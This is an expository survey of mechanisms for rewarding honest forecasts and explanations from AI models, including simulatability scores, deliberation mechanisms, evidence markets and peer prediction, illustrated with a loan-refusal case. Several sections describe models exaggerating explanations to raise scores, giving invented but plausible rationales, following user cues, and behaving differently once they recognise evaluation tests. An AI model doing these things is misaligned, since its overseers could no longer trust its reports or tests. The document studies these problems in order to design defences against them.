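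These experiments tested whether students had judged homework correctly, not whether anyone had explained a model's behaviour. If a reference review doesn't mention a point, ElicitationGPT counts that as approval, because an instructor who mentions no error probably found none. That convention would need to change for model explanations, since an auditor might leave out the postcode simply because nobody tested it.

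### Fitting the rule to human grades

Many proper rules could fill the last step, and some reward things that people don't value. Lu and colleagues therefore search for the proper rule that comes closest to human grades. Each point has six unknown scores, one for each combination of three possible reports and two possible truths. A program chooses these numbers to minimise the average squared difference between the total score and the instructor's grade, under two conditions:

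- An agent that knows the truth about a point can't score higher by reporting anything else.
- An agent that knows only the prior can't do better on average than by leaving the point out.

Both conditions are linear inequalities in the six numbers, so the problem is convex. Any solution that small adjustments can't improve is therefore the best overall, and standard optimisation methods can find it.

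On 516 reviews from two of the same classes, the fitted rule's scores correlated at 0.72 with the instructor's grades, compared with 0.29 for a plain average of V-shaped scores. Its mean squared error was 1.73 on a ten-point scale, against 3.74 for giving every review the average grade. Some of this improvement may not carry over to new reviews, because the program fits a separate rule to each assignment, using only about 23 reviews to set six numbers for every point. The correlation was about the same, at 0.71, when a language model supplied the grades.

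The fitted numbers also show what the instructor cared about, since the score depended a lot on what the student reported about correctness and hardly at all on what they reported about clarity. This freedom to weight points differently could cause problems in the loan case. If the human graders dislike explanations that blame a postcode, the fitted rule still can't score a denial the proposer knows to be false above the truth, because the rule is proper. But it can give the point no weight, and then the proposer loses nothing by leaving the postcode out.

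Both methods need a trusted reference text. Without one, a designer has to compare agents' reports with each other, for example by measuring their mutual information.

### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

A good explanation of why a model refused one applicant should help a reader predict how the model would treat similar applicants. Researchers call this simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2016 and distinguishes two tests. In forward simulation, a predictor sees an input and an explanation, then predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees the original input, output and explanation, then predicts the model's output for a changed input. Recent studies mostly use counterfactual simulation, with language models as predictors because human studies are hard to scale.

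Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit of an explanation with the Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, then

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The denominator is the largest improvement possible. A predictor that goes from 70% to 79% has gained 9 of the 30 points available, so the NSG is 0.3. The NSG is 1 if prediction becomes perfect, 0 if the explanation makes no difference, and negative if the explanation misleads the predictor.

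Accuracy records only which outcome the predictor considered more likely. A logarithmic score also records how confident it was. In the loan case, suppose a predictor sees the application and the refusal, and puts a probability of 0.3 on the decision flipping if the postcode changes. It then reads the critic's explanation, which blames the postcode, and raises the probability to 0.8. The auditor changes the postcode and the model approves the loan, so the gain in log score is

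ln 0.8 − ln 0.3 = 0.98.

If the model had refused again, the change would have been ln 0.2 − ln 0.7 = −1.25. An explanation that raised the forecast only from 0.3 to 0.45 would have gained 0.41 when the decision flipped, but it would not have changed the accuracy, because the predictor would still have expected a refusal.

This is the same formula as the payment in Hanson's market, but the incentive is weaker. An agent in the market chooses its own forecast, whereas the explainer writes a text that the predictor turns into a forecast. A proper scoring rule gives the predictor a reason to forecast honestly, but the explainer does best by writing whatever brings this predictor's forecast closest to the model's behaviour. Suppose changing the postcode flips 80% of similar refusals, and the predictor is sceptical of what it reads. Its forecast moves to 0.6 if the explainer writes that the postcode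 usually decides the outcome, and to 0.8 if the explainer writes that it always does, so the explainer scores higher by exaggerating.

### What predictors learn from explanations

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped predict all 18 models, using 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features. The average NSG ranged from 43% on diabetes to 6% on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

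Some prediction errors have nothing to do with the explanation, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For the open model Qwen3-32B, always predicting the most likely answer would have given an NSG of only 78%. The measured NSG was 36%, so most of the shortfall from 100% had other causes.

The researchers also tested whether the benefit came from a model's knowledge of itself. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so the substituted explanations kept roughly 90% of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a sensible justification that another competent model could have written. A high NSG shows that an explanation is useful for prediction, but it is weak evidence that the explanation reports what happened inside the model.

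Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared models' own explanations with feature attributions, which measure how much each part of the input influenced the output. They used 1,204 pairs of reading-comprehension questions, each pair about a single passage. For each of three small open models, GPT-5 mini received an explanation of the model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second.

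| Explanation | Extra exact predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Influential sentence plus its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Explanation the model gave after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
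| Most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Quoting only the most influential sentence was several times as useful as the explanation the model gave after answering. A language model's fluent rewrite of the influential evidence was less useful than that explanation for all three models. The lead of step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret. In one example, the predictor had to say how a model would answer a question about when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. The reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions no such office, which almost reveals the answer. Reasoning by Meta's Llama model raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama itself by 24.0 points, but it also raised accuracy for other models by an average of 18.2 points. Much of the reasoning's value therefore came from information about the passage.

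Results also depend on how researchers change the questions and who makes the predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" They replaced key terms with related ones, changed "all" to "some", added background facts or altered assumptions. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker of two language-model predictors and 15 points for the stronger one. The weaker predictor usually gained most when a key term changed, while the stronger one's gains were among its largest for changes such as "all" to "some". Predictors could decline to guess, so accuracy may have improved partly because they answered more often. In a smaller study, people also predicted GPT-4's answers better after reading its explanations.

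### Explanations that mislead strong predictors

Karvonen and colleagues studied messier cases by looking for unexpected behaviour in responses to real user prompts. In one, a small Qwen model had to pick two television shows from a list of 14, and it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. The reason given in its reasoning was the show's popularity. When they moved the show from the start of the list to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show's position in the list did more to cause the choice than its popularity did, even though popularity may justify choosing it.

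The researchers then trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to write explanations like those an investigating model had reached through experiments. Five predictors, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Before training, the Qwen models' explanations didn't help any of the predictors. After training, the explanations helped the weakest predictors but misled the strongest, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

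The same explanation can help one predictor and hurt another. Suppose its claims point to the right answer 70% of the time. A predictor that is right 60% of the time on its own gains by following them, while one that is right 80% of the time loses. So if a designer trains an explainer against a weak predictor, the reward can keep rising while the explanations get no better than what a strong predictor would infer on its own.

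Mayne and colleagues' more positive results may reflect their simpler tasks, in which models classified short records with clearly labelled features. The conversations in this study were long, and several parts of a prompt could plausibly have caused the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activations, but none improved on predictions from the conversation alone. One tool's output often described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but it stated a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

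A narrower kind of training worked better. The researchers showed each model a specific edit and asked only whether it would change the model's behaviour. After about 37,000 training questions for the smaller model and 40,000 for the larger, both predicted about as well as Opus 4.8 on new cases, including prompts from a different source. If a model answered such questions with probabilities, a proper scoring rule could score its answers without anyone having to interpret text. But a small model trained on data about another small model predicted that model's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. The training therefore seems to teach facts about a model that a different model could learn equally well.

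### What a reward for predictability favours

A model rewarded for simulatability can increase its reward by describing its behaviour better or by behaving in a way that is easier to describe.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. In one set of experiments, they added a cue to the prompt, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and then removed it to see whether it had changed the model's answer. On questions about logical entailment, a monitor reading the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b initially detected 12% of the answers that a cue had changed. After the model was trained, the monitor detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

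The reward measures only whether the model's causal account is accurate, so it did not discourage the model from following cues. In one example, the trained model argued that an action was wrong, then wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the answer the user preferred. Likewise, a lender's model that refused everyone from certain postcodes, and said so, could earn a perfect score. A designer therefore needs a separate check on whether the decisions are right.

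With more general changes to the questions, training improved prediction by only about 2 percentage points. On two of the four datasets, prediction improved because the model's answers had become more consistent, not because of the reasoning. A predictor that saw only the model's original answer improved as well.

In the loan case, suppose the proposer attributes a refusal to low income when the postcode caused it. Training the lender's model to ignore postcodes could make the explanation accurate. That change might be an improvement, but the explanation given to the first applicant would still have been false. Training could also lead the model to refuse everyone below a fixed income, only because that rule is easy to state.

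Rewarding the gain over an unaided prediction creates the opposite incentive, because a model could increase its reward by becoming harder to predict without its explanation. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 90%, the NSG is 0.67. If the model behaves more strangely, so that the unaided predictor reaches only 50% and the explanation still raises accuracy to 90%, the NSG is 0.8. Hase and Potts's results point towards more predictable answers instead, but their reward depended mainly on whether the prediction with the reasoning was correct.

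Training a model to explain itself can also change its behaviour, even when the training doesn't directly reward predictability. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change if a cue were removed. The correct statements were based on the model's behaviour before this training, but its behaviour drifted as training went on. When the researchers also penalised departures from the original behaviour, the model's explanations fitted its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. In cases where the two called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on three tasks. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

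Guo and colleagues also found signs that the explanations and the behaviour shared some internal computation. They transferred activations from one prompt to another and measured how much this changed the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and at 0.53 in the one trained without it. When further training changed the model's behaviour, the explanations changed to match without new examples. This suggests that the explanations can change with the behaviour and do not merely repeat what the model learned to write.

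A designer can limit the incentive to change behaviour by freezing the decision-making model and training a separate explainer. If one model must both decide and explain, penalising changes in its behaviour helps. Karvonen and colleagues applied such a penalty to 1% of their training samples and kept ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, although predictions did not improve.

### Why the explainer must not know the tests

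A proposer that knows the test questions can answer them without explaining the rest of the model's behaviour. If it knows that the auditor will change only the postcode, it can write "a different postcode would lead to approval" and get the full score while leaving out every other influence.

Researchers faced a simpler version of this problem when they tested whether a predictor could recover a model's answer to the original question. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) found that explanations often gave that answer away, which made it easy to predict without understanding the model. About 86% of explanations did this for one system that answered commonsense questions. The paper proposed scoring the explanations that leaked the answer separately from those that didn't, then averaging the two results. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022)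 notes that this correction can fail when leakage is very common. Leaking the original answer doesn't matter in counterfactual tests, because the predictor already knows it, but the answers to the new questions must stay hidden.

Drawing the tests at random after the explainer submits its text makes a list of answers much less useful. An application with ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 possible versions. Listing the model's decisions for 20 of them covers less than 2%, while a short statement of the model's rule could cover them all.

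The model that made the decision still has to answer the tests, and it may recognise them because two applications that differ only in the postcode are easy to spot. It could then follow its stated rule on the tests and a different rule on real applicants. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that models had detected the evaluation. Mixing the tests with ordinary applications makes them harder to recognise. The auditor can also record the model's answers before requesting an explanation, so that the model can't adjust them to fit the explanation.

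The tests should also vary in type, because a model may learn to be open only about the influences they cover. Hase and Potts trained models on six kinds of cue and found that the improvement extended to six others, but hardly at all to cues that argued against an answer. A score combining detection and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Training on cues also did not improve predictions for more general changes to the questions.

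Finally, some tests need to change several features at once. When low income and the postcode are each enough for a refusal, changing only one leaves the refusal in place. Tests that change one feature therefore can't distinguish the true explanation, that either factor is enough, from a false one, that the model would refuse this applicant whatever the application contained. If the auditor changes both, the model approves the loan, which only the true explanation predicted.

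## How can agents be paid for their reasons as well as their forecasts?

A proper scoring rule pays two agents the same amount for the same forecast, whatever reasons they give. Srinivasan and colleagues designed what they call a deliberation mechanism to pay for the reasons too. Each agent submits a forecast and a rationale, from which later agents can learn what evidence the forecast already includes. The mechanism needs an outcome to compare with the forecasts, but no reference text.

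In the loan case, that outcome could be the result of the auditor's rerun with a different postcode, which is evidence about what caused the refusal. It could also be whether an approved borrower repays, which is evidence about whether the approval was right.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose that, before anyone looks into the case, the rerun has a 0.5 chance of ending in approval. Agents A and B investigate separately, and each reports 0.7. The right way to combine their reports depends on what they found.

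A might have found that the model approved an almost identical application from another postcode, while B found a remark about the neighbourhood in the model's written reasoning. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their effects on the odds multiply. A probability of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3, so the combined odds are 49 to 9, a probability of 0.845. But if both agents found the same application, the second report adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.7. The agents report the same probabilities in both cases, so we need their reasons to tell which case holds.

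The error grows quickly with the number of agents. If ten agents report 0.7 because of the same application, treating their evidence as independent gives a combined probability above 0.999.

### A model of overlapping evidence

Srinivasan and colleagues treat each expert's evidence as a sum of small independent pieces, some of which other experts also hold. A rationale reveals these pieces individually, not just the total given by the forecast. Writing a rationale doesn't change the expert's own forecast, which already takes all of their pieces into account. A rationale helps only when other experts write them too, because finding shared pieces requires comparing rationales.

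The model uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. One unit is the average amount by which a single expert's evidence moves the log-odds towards the truth, and ρ is the share of evidence that any two experts have in common. The evidence follows normal distributions, and everyone knows ρ.

If t experts report only their beliefs, the best method is to add up the shifts in log-odds that their evidence supports and divide by 1 + (t − 1)ρ. The expected total is then

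t / (1 + (t − 1)ρ) units.

If they also give rationales, everyone can count each piece once. The expected total becomes the sum of what each expert adds:

1 + (1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)^(1 + α) + (1 − ρ)^(1 + 2α) + …,

with one term per expert. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast new information runs out. When it is close to 0, all the overlap lies in one common core of evidence, and each newcomer adds nearly as much as the last. When it is 1, newcomers run out of new information as fast as the model allows.

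With an overlap of 0.5 and α = 1, three experts contribute 1, 0.5 and 0.25 units, or 1.75 in total. Without rationales, their total is 3/2 = 1.5 units. The table gives the same comparison for other numbers of experts.

| Experts | Beliefs only | With rationales, α = 1 | With rationales, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.63 |
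| No limit | 2 | 2 | 2.71 |

Three experts who give rationales therefore do as well as seven who don't, since both groups reach 1.75 units. With α = 1, both methods approach the same limit, and rationales only reduce the number of experts needed to get close to it. With α = 0.5, four experts with rationales reach more than any number could without them.

The differences are smaller in probability terms. If one unit of evidence moves a forecast from 0.5 to 0.7, 1.5 units would move it from 0.5 to 0.78 and 1.75 units to 0.815.

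Rationales add nothing when the overlap ρ is 0 or 1. With no overlap, adding the log-odds is already correct, and with complete overlap any one report is enough. Rationales help most when the overlap is moderate and new agents still have a lot to add.

This comparison probably understates the value of reasons because it assumes that everyone knows the overlap. In the example of A and B, the overlap is either 0 or 1. Rationales have no value in the model at either extreme, but an observer who doesn't know which one applies needs them to find out. Dividing by a known overlap also corrects only for the average case. With ρ = 0.5, the formula turns two reports of 0.7 into 0.756. The agents' reasons might show that the shared evidence accounted for all of both reports, in which case 0.7 is correct, or for none of either, in which case 0.845 is correct.

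### The game

In the deliberation mechanism, the experts report to a supervisor, who acts as the judge and has no evidence of its own. The supervisor reports to a principal, who wants the forecast and pays for it.

1. An expert arrives, reads all earlier reports and the supervisor's past forecasts, and combines them with its own evidence.
2. It reports the resulting probability and decides whether to write a rationale, which costs it an amount c.
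3. The supervisor reads the report and gives the principal an updated forecast.
4. The next expert arrives, and the process repeats until the mechanism ends.
5. Once the outcome is known, each expert earns the improvement in the supervisor's log score that followed its report, multiplied by a payment rate a. The supervisor earns the log score of each of its forecasts, minus the score of the prior.

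A market scoring rule applied to the supervisor's forecasts sets the experts' payment. Each expert reports only once, so it can't profit by misleading others first and correcting the forecast later.

Suppose agents A and B have independent evidence and report in turn. A's report moves the supervisor's probability from 0.5 to 0.7. B reads A's rationale, sees that its own evidence is new, and reports 0.845.

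| | Payment if the model approves | Payment if the model refuses | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.336 | −0.511 | 0.082 |
| B moves the forecast from 0.7 to 0.845 | 0.188 | −0.659 | 0.057 |

The last column uses each agent's belief at the time it reports. If A exaggerated and reported 0.8, the supervisor would move to 0.8 and A's expected payment would fall to 0.054.

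### Why experts would keep their reasons to themselves

A supervisor that trusts the experts doesn't need their rationales. The latest expert has already combined everything known so far, so the supervisor does best by copying that expert's forecast. A would therefore move the forecast to 0.7 and earn 0.082 points whether or not it wrote a rationale. If writing one takes any effort, A is better off leaving it out.

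Its silence harms those who come later. B can't tell whether A saw the same application, and the supervisor's later forecasts are less accurate as a result. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the supervisor's expected score is higher at every step when all experts give rationales, provided the overlap is between 0 and 1. (For the first expert alone, the formulas give the same result with and without rationales, so the gain really starts with the second.)

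Their solution is for the supervisor to commit in advance to ignoring any report without a rationale. A silent expert then leaves the forecast unchanged and earns nothing. An expert that writes a rationale earns its share of the improvement, minus the cost of writing. Writing is worthwhile if

a > c / (expected improvement in the log score).

If a rationale costs 10 cents to write, A needs a rate of more than $1.22 per point and B more than $1.77. Later experts usually add less, so they need higher rates. Hanson's market caps the principal's loss, but unequal rates remove that cap. Suppose A wrongly moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.01, and B, at twice A's rate, moves it to 0.7. If the model approves, the two payments total 4.6 points, compared with 0.34 at equal rates. The supervisor's pay is extra and, with a prior of 0.5, can reach 0.69 points for every expert that reports.

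The paper sets the rate using an average over all the evidence an expert might have. An expert that has already seen its evidence can calculate its expected reward more precisely. If its evidence would move the forecast only from 0.70 to 0.75, it expects to earn 0.006 points, which is worth less than a cent at A's rate and doesn't cover the 10-cent cost of writing. So experts with weak evidence may stay silent, unless they have to decide whether to write before they investigate.

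The commitment also has to be binding. When an honest expert reports 0.7 without a rationale, the supervisor expects to lose 0.082 points by staying at 0.5, so it has an incentive to break its promise, and a person might well do so. A program can enforce the rule by rejecting reports without rationales before the supervisor sees them. But it also has to recognise empty rationales, because the theory assumes that the supervisor can tell whether an expert made the effort.

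Writing takes a language model very little compute, and in training it may not lower the model's reward unless the developer penalises length. Without the commitment, however, the reward gives the model no reason to explain its forecast, and even a slight length penalty would favour leaving the explanation out.

### Strict for beliefs, weak for rationales

With the commitment in place and a high enough rate, it is an equilibrium for every expert to write a rationale and for everyone to report truthfully. The guarantee is strict for beliefs, meaning that any misreport lowers the expert's expected payment, but only weak for rationales, where the expert can't gain by lying but may not lose anything either.

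The payment depends only on how the supervisor's forecast changes. If A's real evidence is the similar application, A could instead claim to have found a remark in the model's reasoning. If this invented reason also supports a forecast of 0.7, the supervisor still moves to 0.7 and A still expects 0.082 points. The supervisor ignores reports whose reasons don't fit the stated belief, but this check doesn't catch invented reasons that do fit.

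A's false rationale harms B. Suppose B has found the same application that A actually used. B reads A's rationale, wrongly concludes that its own evidence is new, and reports 0.845 when the evidence supports only 0.7. B's true expected payment is −0.066, and the final forecast is too high.

A rationale in this mechanism is a claim about what led the expert to its forecast, but the mechanism does not specifically reward the expert for reporting this faithfully. A language model could reach a forecast one way, justify it with a different but plausible argument of matching strength, and earn just as much as if it had given its actual reasons.

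Small differences can easily break this tie between true and false rationales. The proof assumes that both take the same effort to produce, but a model may need to run experiments to find out what drove its own forecast, whereas a plausible argument takes one paragraph. Any effort saved makes the false rationale strictly better. Other parts of the training reward can also do this if they favour one kind of reason, as when a reward model gives lower scores to rationales that mention postcodes.

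### Would a share of future scores fix this?

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a fix in one sentence, without a formula or proof. Each expert would also receive a reward based on the supervisor's later log scores. Only a true rationale lets later experts combine the evidence efficiently, so an expert who gave a false one would forgo some of that reward.

Suppose that A in the example receives k times the supervisor's final log score on top of its normal payment. If A cites the application honestly, B recognises it and the final forecast stays at 0.7, which has an expected score of −0.611. If A invents a reason, B counts the application again and the forecast rises to 0.845, which has an expected score of −0.677. Lying now loses A 0.066k points in expectation, so the repair works here.

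It works because B happened to hold the same evidence. If only one later expert in ten would share it, and the others would combine correctly with either rationale, A's expected loss falls to 0.0066k. With k = 1 and a rate of a dollar per point, that is less than a cent, so A would still profit from a lie that was slightly cheaper to produce than the truth. If nobody else could have found the application, describing it falsely may not change any later forecast, and A would then lose nothing. No forecasts come after the last expert's, so its rationale remains only weakly truthful unless it believes that someone may follow.

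The repair also relies on later experts reasoning correctly. Suppose B is about to move the forecast from 0.7 to 0.845 because of an irrelevant remark in the model's output. A foresees this and falsely writes that its own forecast already accounts for the remark. B then leaves the forecast at 0.7, and A's bonus is 0.066k higher than if it had told the truth. The bonus rewards the rationale that leads to the best final forecast, and when agents make predictable mistakes, that rationale may be false.

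Paying experts a share of future scores is also expensive. If ten experts each receive the full final score, the principal pays ten times for the same accuracy, and an expert that contributed nothing is still paid for the others' success. A fixed entry fee would recover some of the money without changing the incentives of those who take part, although it might deter experts with little to add.

### Paying for evidence separately

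Yiling Chen, who helped design the deliberation mechanism, also worked on a later alternative, *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that requiring a rationale excludes agents who can't put their reasons into words and those who draw a different conclusion from evidence already on the record. In its market, an agent can submit a forecast, evidence or both.

The market multiplies log scores by a number β, which falls as the quality of the evidence on record rises. An agent that changes the forecast and adds evidence receives

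β_new · ln(new probability of the actual outcome) − β_old · ln(old probability of the actual outcome).

Log scores are never positive, so a smaller β brings them closer to zero, and the agent that lowered β keeps the difference. Suppose the forecast is 0.7 and A's evidence lowers β from 1 to 0.9. Even if A leaves the forecast alone, it gains either way, earning 0.036 points if the model approves and 0.120 if it refuses, an expected 0.061. At a forecast of 0.95, A would earn an expected 0.020 for the same evidence, so the expected reward for evidence is largest when the outcome is most uncertain.

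Hossain and colleagues prove that, when the market settles on an observed outcome, an agent strictly gains by submitting all its evidence together with its true belief, so the supervisor no longer needs to threaten to ignore anyone. For a yes-or-no question, the total loss is at most ln 2 times the starting value of β, however the payments vary.

The proof assumes that agents already have their evidence without spending effort or money to get it, and that they can withhold it but not fake it. In practice, a language model acting as a judge must give no credit to evidence that is irrelevant, wrong or already on the record. The basic design doesn't penalize agents for submitting evidence that fails this check, so if the judge accepts even a few invented items, agents can profit by submitting many of them, ignoring the effort of writing them.

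Agents in the market would be poor judges of one another's evidence. Each accepted item lowers β and reduces what later forecasters can earn, so an agent that plans to trade later would prefer that others' evidence be rejected.

The market also pays agents for good evidence even if it didn't influence their own forecasts. An agent could base its forecast on the model's written reasoning, then look up a similar application and earn a reward for submitting it as evidence. That evidence is useful to someone who wants to know whether the postcode caused the refusal, but it doesn't show how the agent reached its forecast. Under the deliberation mechanism, agents are at least asked to explain that.

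### Language models as supervisors

Srinivasan and colleagues see language models as the natural supervisors because the job is to read text and update a forecast. Using a model removes the cost of paying a supervisor. The model can also maintain a single summary of the evidence so far, so each new expert doesn't have to read every earlier rationale.

In the theory, the supervisor copies a truthful expert's forecast. A language model supervisor that forms its own view may be too sceptical of some arguments, giving the expert the same reason to exaggerate as an explainer facing a sceptical predictor. The forecast could still be honest in effect even if the rationale is not.

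A second risk arises if the same model also decides what the outcome was, for example by reading a long log of the auditor's rerun. An expert could then gain by exaggerating in its report if this sways the recorded outcome, just as a newspaper can improve its score by predicting a bank run if the prediction makes the run more likely.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* gives a general bound on how much this problem can weaken the incentive to report honestly. If the probabilities of the recorded outcomes differ by at most ε from those an uninfluenced process would give, and the payment varies by at most L between outcomes, then the advantage of honest reporting shrinks by at most 2Lε. Raising the payments doesn't help against this kind of influence, because it raises L in proportion. The bound applies only to payments with a fixed range, so it doesn't cover an uncapped log score. Keeping the experts'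 rationales away from whatever records the outcome avoids the problem.

It matters even more when no outcome is available and the supervisor's final forecast is used instead. Srinivasan and colleagues also propose this variant, which the next section discusses.

### Deliberation trees

One supervisor may be unable to read hundreds of rationales, so a deliberation tree divides the experts into small groups. Each group has a local supervisor that combines the group's reports into one forecast and one rationale. A higher supervisor treats these as reports from experts, and the tree can have more levels. With 100 experts in groups of ten, each local supervisor reads ten rationales and the top supervisor reads ten combined rationales.

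Supervisors at every level ignore reports without rationales, so the local supervisors have a reason to write summaries. Every forecast still receives a proper score, so agents still have a strict incentive to report their beliefs honestly.

The summaries have the same weakness as the rationales, and here an omission can do more damage. Suppose all ten groups discover the same application, and each reports 0.7. If the summaries name the application, the top supervisor counts it once. If they contain only "comparable cases suggest approval", the top supervisor can't tell whether there were ten applications or one, and treating them as ten produces the near-certainty in the earlier example. A local supervisor that leaves out the source loses nothing if its summary still supports the same forecast. A designer could require each summary to list its sources in a fixed format so that a program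 can find repeats, although the program wouldn't detect that two listed documents both draw on a third.

The paper also describes a market version in which experts send money along with their reports. The experts choose how much to risk, and the supervisor decides which trade their rationale justifies and makes it on their behalf.

### Tests with language models

Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiments and name them, along with applications to language models, as the next steps. Later studies have tested whether models benefit from exchanging reasons, but without the mechanism's payments. These studies all measure the accuracy of answers or forecasts, so they can show whether a decision is right but not why a model made it.

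*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) provides the closest comparison between sharing reasons and sharing numbers. Groups of three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, estimated how many discs were in a jar, across 14 photographs. They then discussed each photograph for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. The mean squared error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.195 for the average of a group's first estimates and 0.164 for its agreed answer. In another condition, the models revised their estimates after seeing only each other's numbers, which also helped, but less than discussion did.

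The result fits the theory, but the reasons may explain only part of it. The models that held discussions could revise their answers many times, while the others revised theirs once. The discussion messages also averaged only seven words, which leaves little room to compare evidence.

In the same study, groups forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. Combining the groups' agreed forecasts was more accurate than averaging the individual forecasts for 31 of them. Google's model alone did even better, but it had been the weakest of the three at reviewing papers and detecting sabotage, so nobody could have known in advance to rely on it.

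Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used larger models and harder questions. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast 202 events from a public tournament, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then updated once. When all three had the same background information, the log loss of the group's median forecast improved by about 4%, from 0.501 to 0.481. This was the only significant result among four comparisons (p = 0.017), and it would not be significant after a strict correction for running four tests. The study had no condition in which models saw only the forecasts, so it can't show how much the reasons contributed.

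It also tried to test the pooling of evidence directly by giving each model different information. The improvement was about the same size, 0.022, but too variable to be significant. The extra information did not improve the models' forecasts even before they exchanged anything, so there was little of value to pool. A fair test of the overlap model would need to use evidence shown to improve forecasts and divide it among the experts in known proportions.

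Both studies found no benefit when the three participants were copies of one model. The overlap model could explain this, since copies that see the same input hold nearly the same evidence, and rationales add nothing when the overlap is complete. Copies may also make the same reasoning errors, which exchanging evidence would not correct. Under either explanation, a designer who plans to use copies of the lender's model as experts should include different models and give them different things to investigate.

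A third study, *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025), tested Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal "AI safety via market making", in which one model tries to change another's forecast as much as possible. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this proposal the closest in spirit to their own design. In the study, a model stated a probability and a second copy argued against it, for up to ten rounds or until the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of each other. Across five sets of factual, moral and commonsense questions, the final answers of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B were 11 to 18 percentage points more accurate than its first answers. GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +2.5 points, and OpenAI's two open models got worse on four of the five sets.

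The gain was measured against the model's first answer, so some of it may come from the chance to reconsider. The arguing model also had a different goal from an expert in the deliberation mechanism. It was prompted to shift the probability as far as possible in either direction, so a persuasive falsehood worked as well as the truth. An expert that used a falsehood to move the supervisor from 0.7 to 0.2 would lose 1.25 points if the model then approved the loan.

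## What can be done when nobody can check the answer?

A scoring rule needs an outcome, and a textual score needs a trusted reference or a test of the model. Sometimes none of these is available. No later event shows whether the lender was right to refuse a loan, and if the lender has since deleted the model, nobody can rerun it to find out why it refused. Peer prediction replaces the missing outcome with another agent's report. In principle it can score reports on whether the decision was right or on why the model made it, but nearly all the experiments below test whether answers are right, and none tests a causal account of a model's decision.

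### Predicting another agent's report

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed the method for product reviews, but their example also applies to the loan case. The postcode decides half of all refusals, and agents A and B separately investigate whether it decided a particular one. An investigation finds signs that the postcode was decisive in 85% of the cases where it was and 45% of the cases where it wasn't.

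If A finds no signs, there is still a 54% chance that B finds some, so paying for matching reports would give A an incentive to falsely report signs. Miller and colleagues instead use A's report to forecast B's report, and pay A the log score of that forecast.

| What A reports | Forecast that B reports signs | A's expected score after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of the postcode | 0.71 | −0.75 |
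| No signs | 0.54 | −0.69 |

The designer calculates the forecast, so A only has to report what it found. If B is truthful, B's report serves as the outcome, and A does best by being truthful too. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium, as long as different findings lead to different forecasts.

The payment can also cover the cost of investigating, but the incentive in this example is weak. An honest investigator scores −0.632 on average, while an agent that skips the work and always claims to have found signs scores −0.656. If an investigation costs 10 cents, the designer has to pay about $4.15 per point to make investigating worthwhile.

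The laziness becomes more attractive when other agents are lazy too. If both agents always claim to have found signs, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, which is better than they would score by working honestly. If the designer compares each agent with a random member of a group of 100, even a coalition of nine that always claims to have found signs does better than it would by telling the truth. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) analyses peer prediction against such coalitions when their size has a fixed limit.

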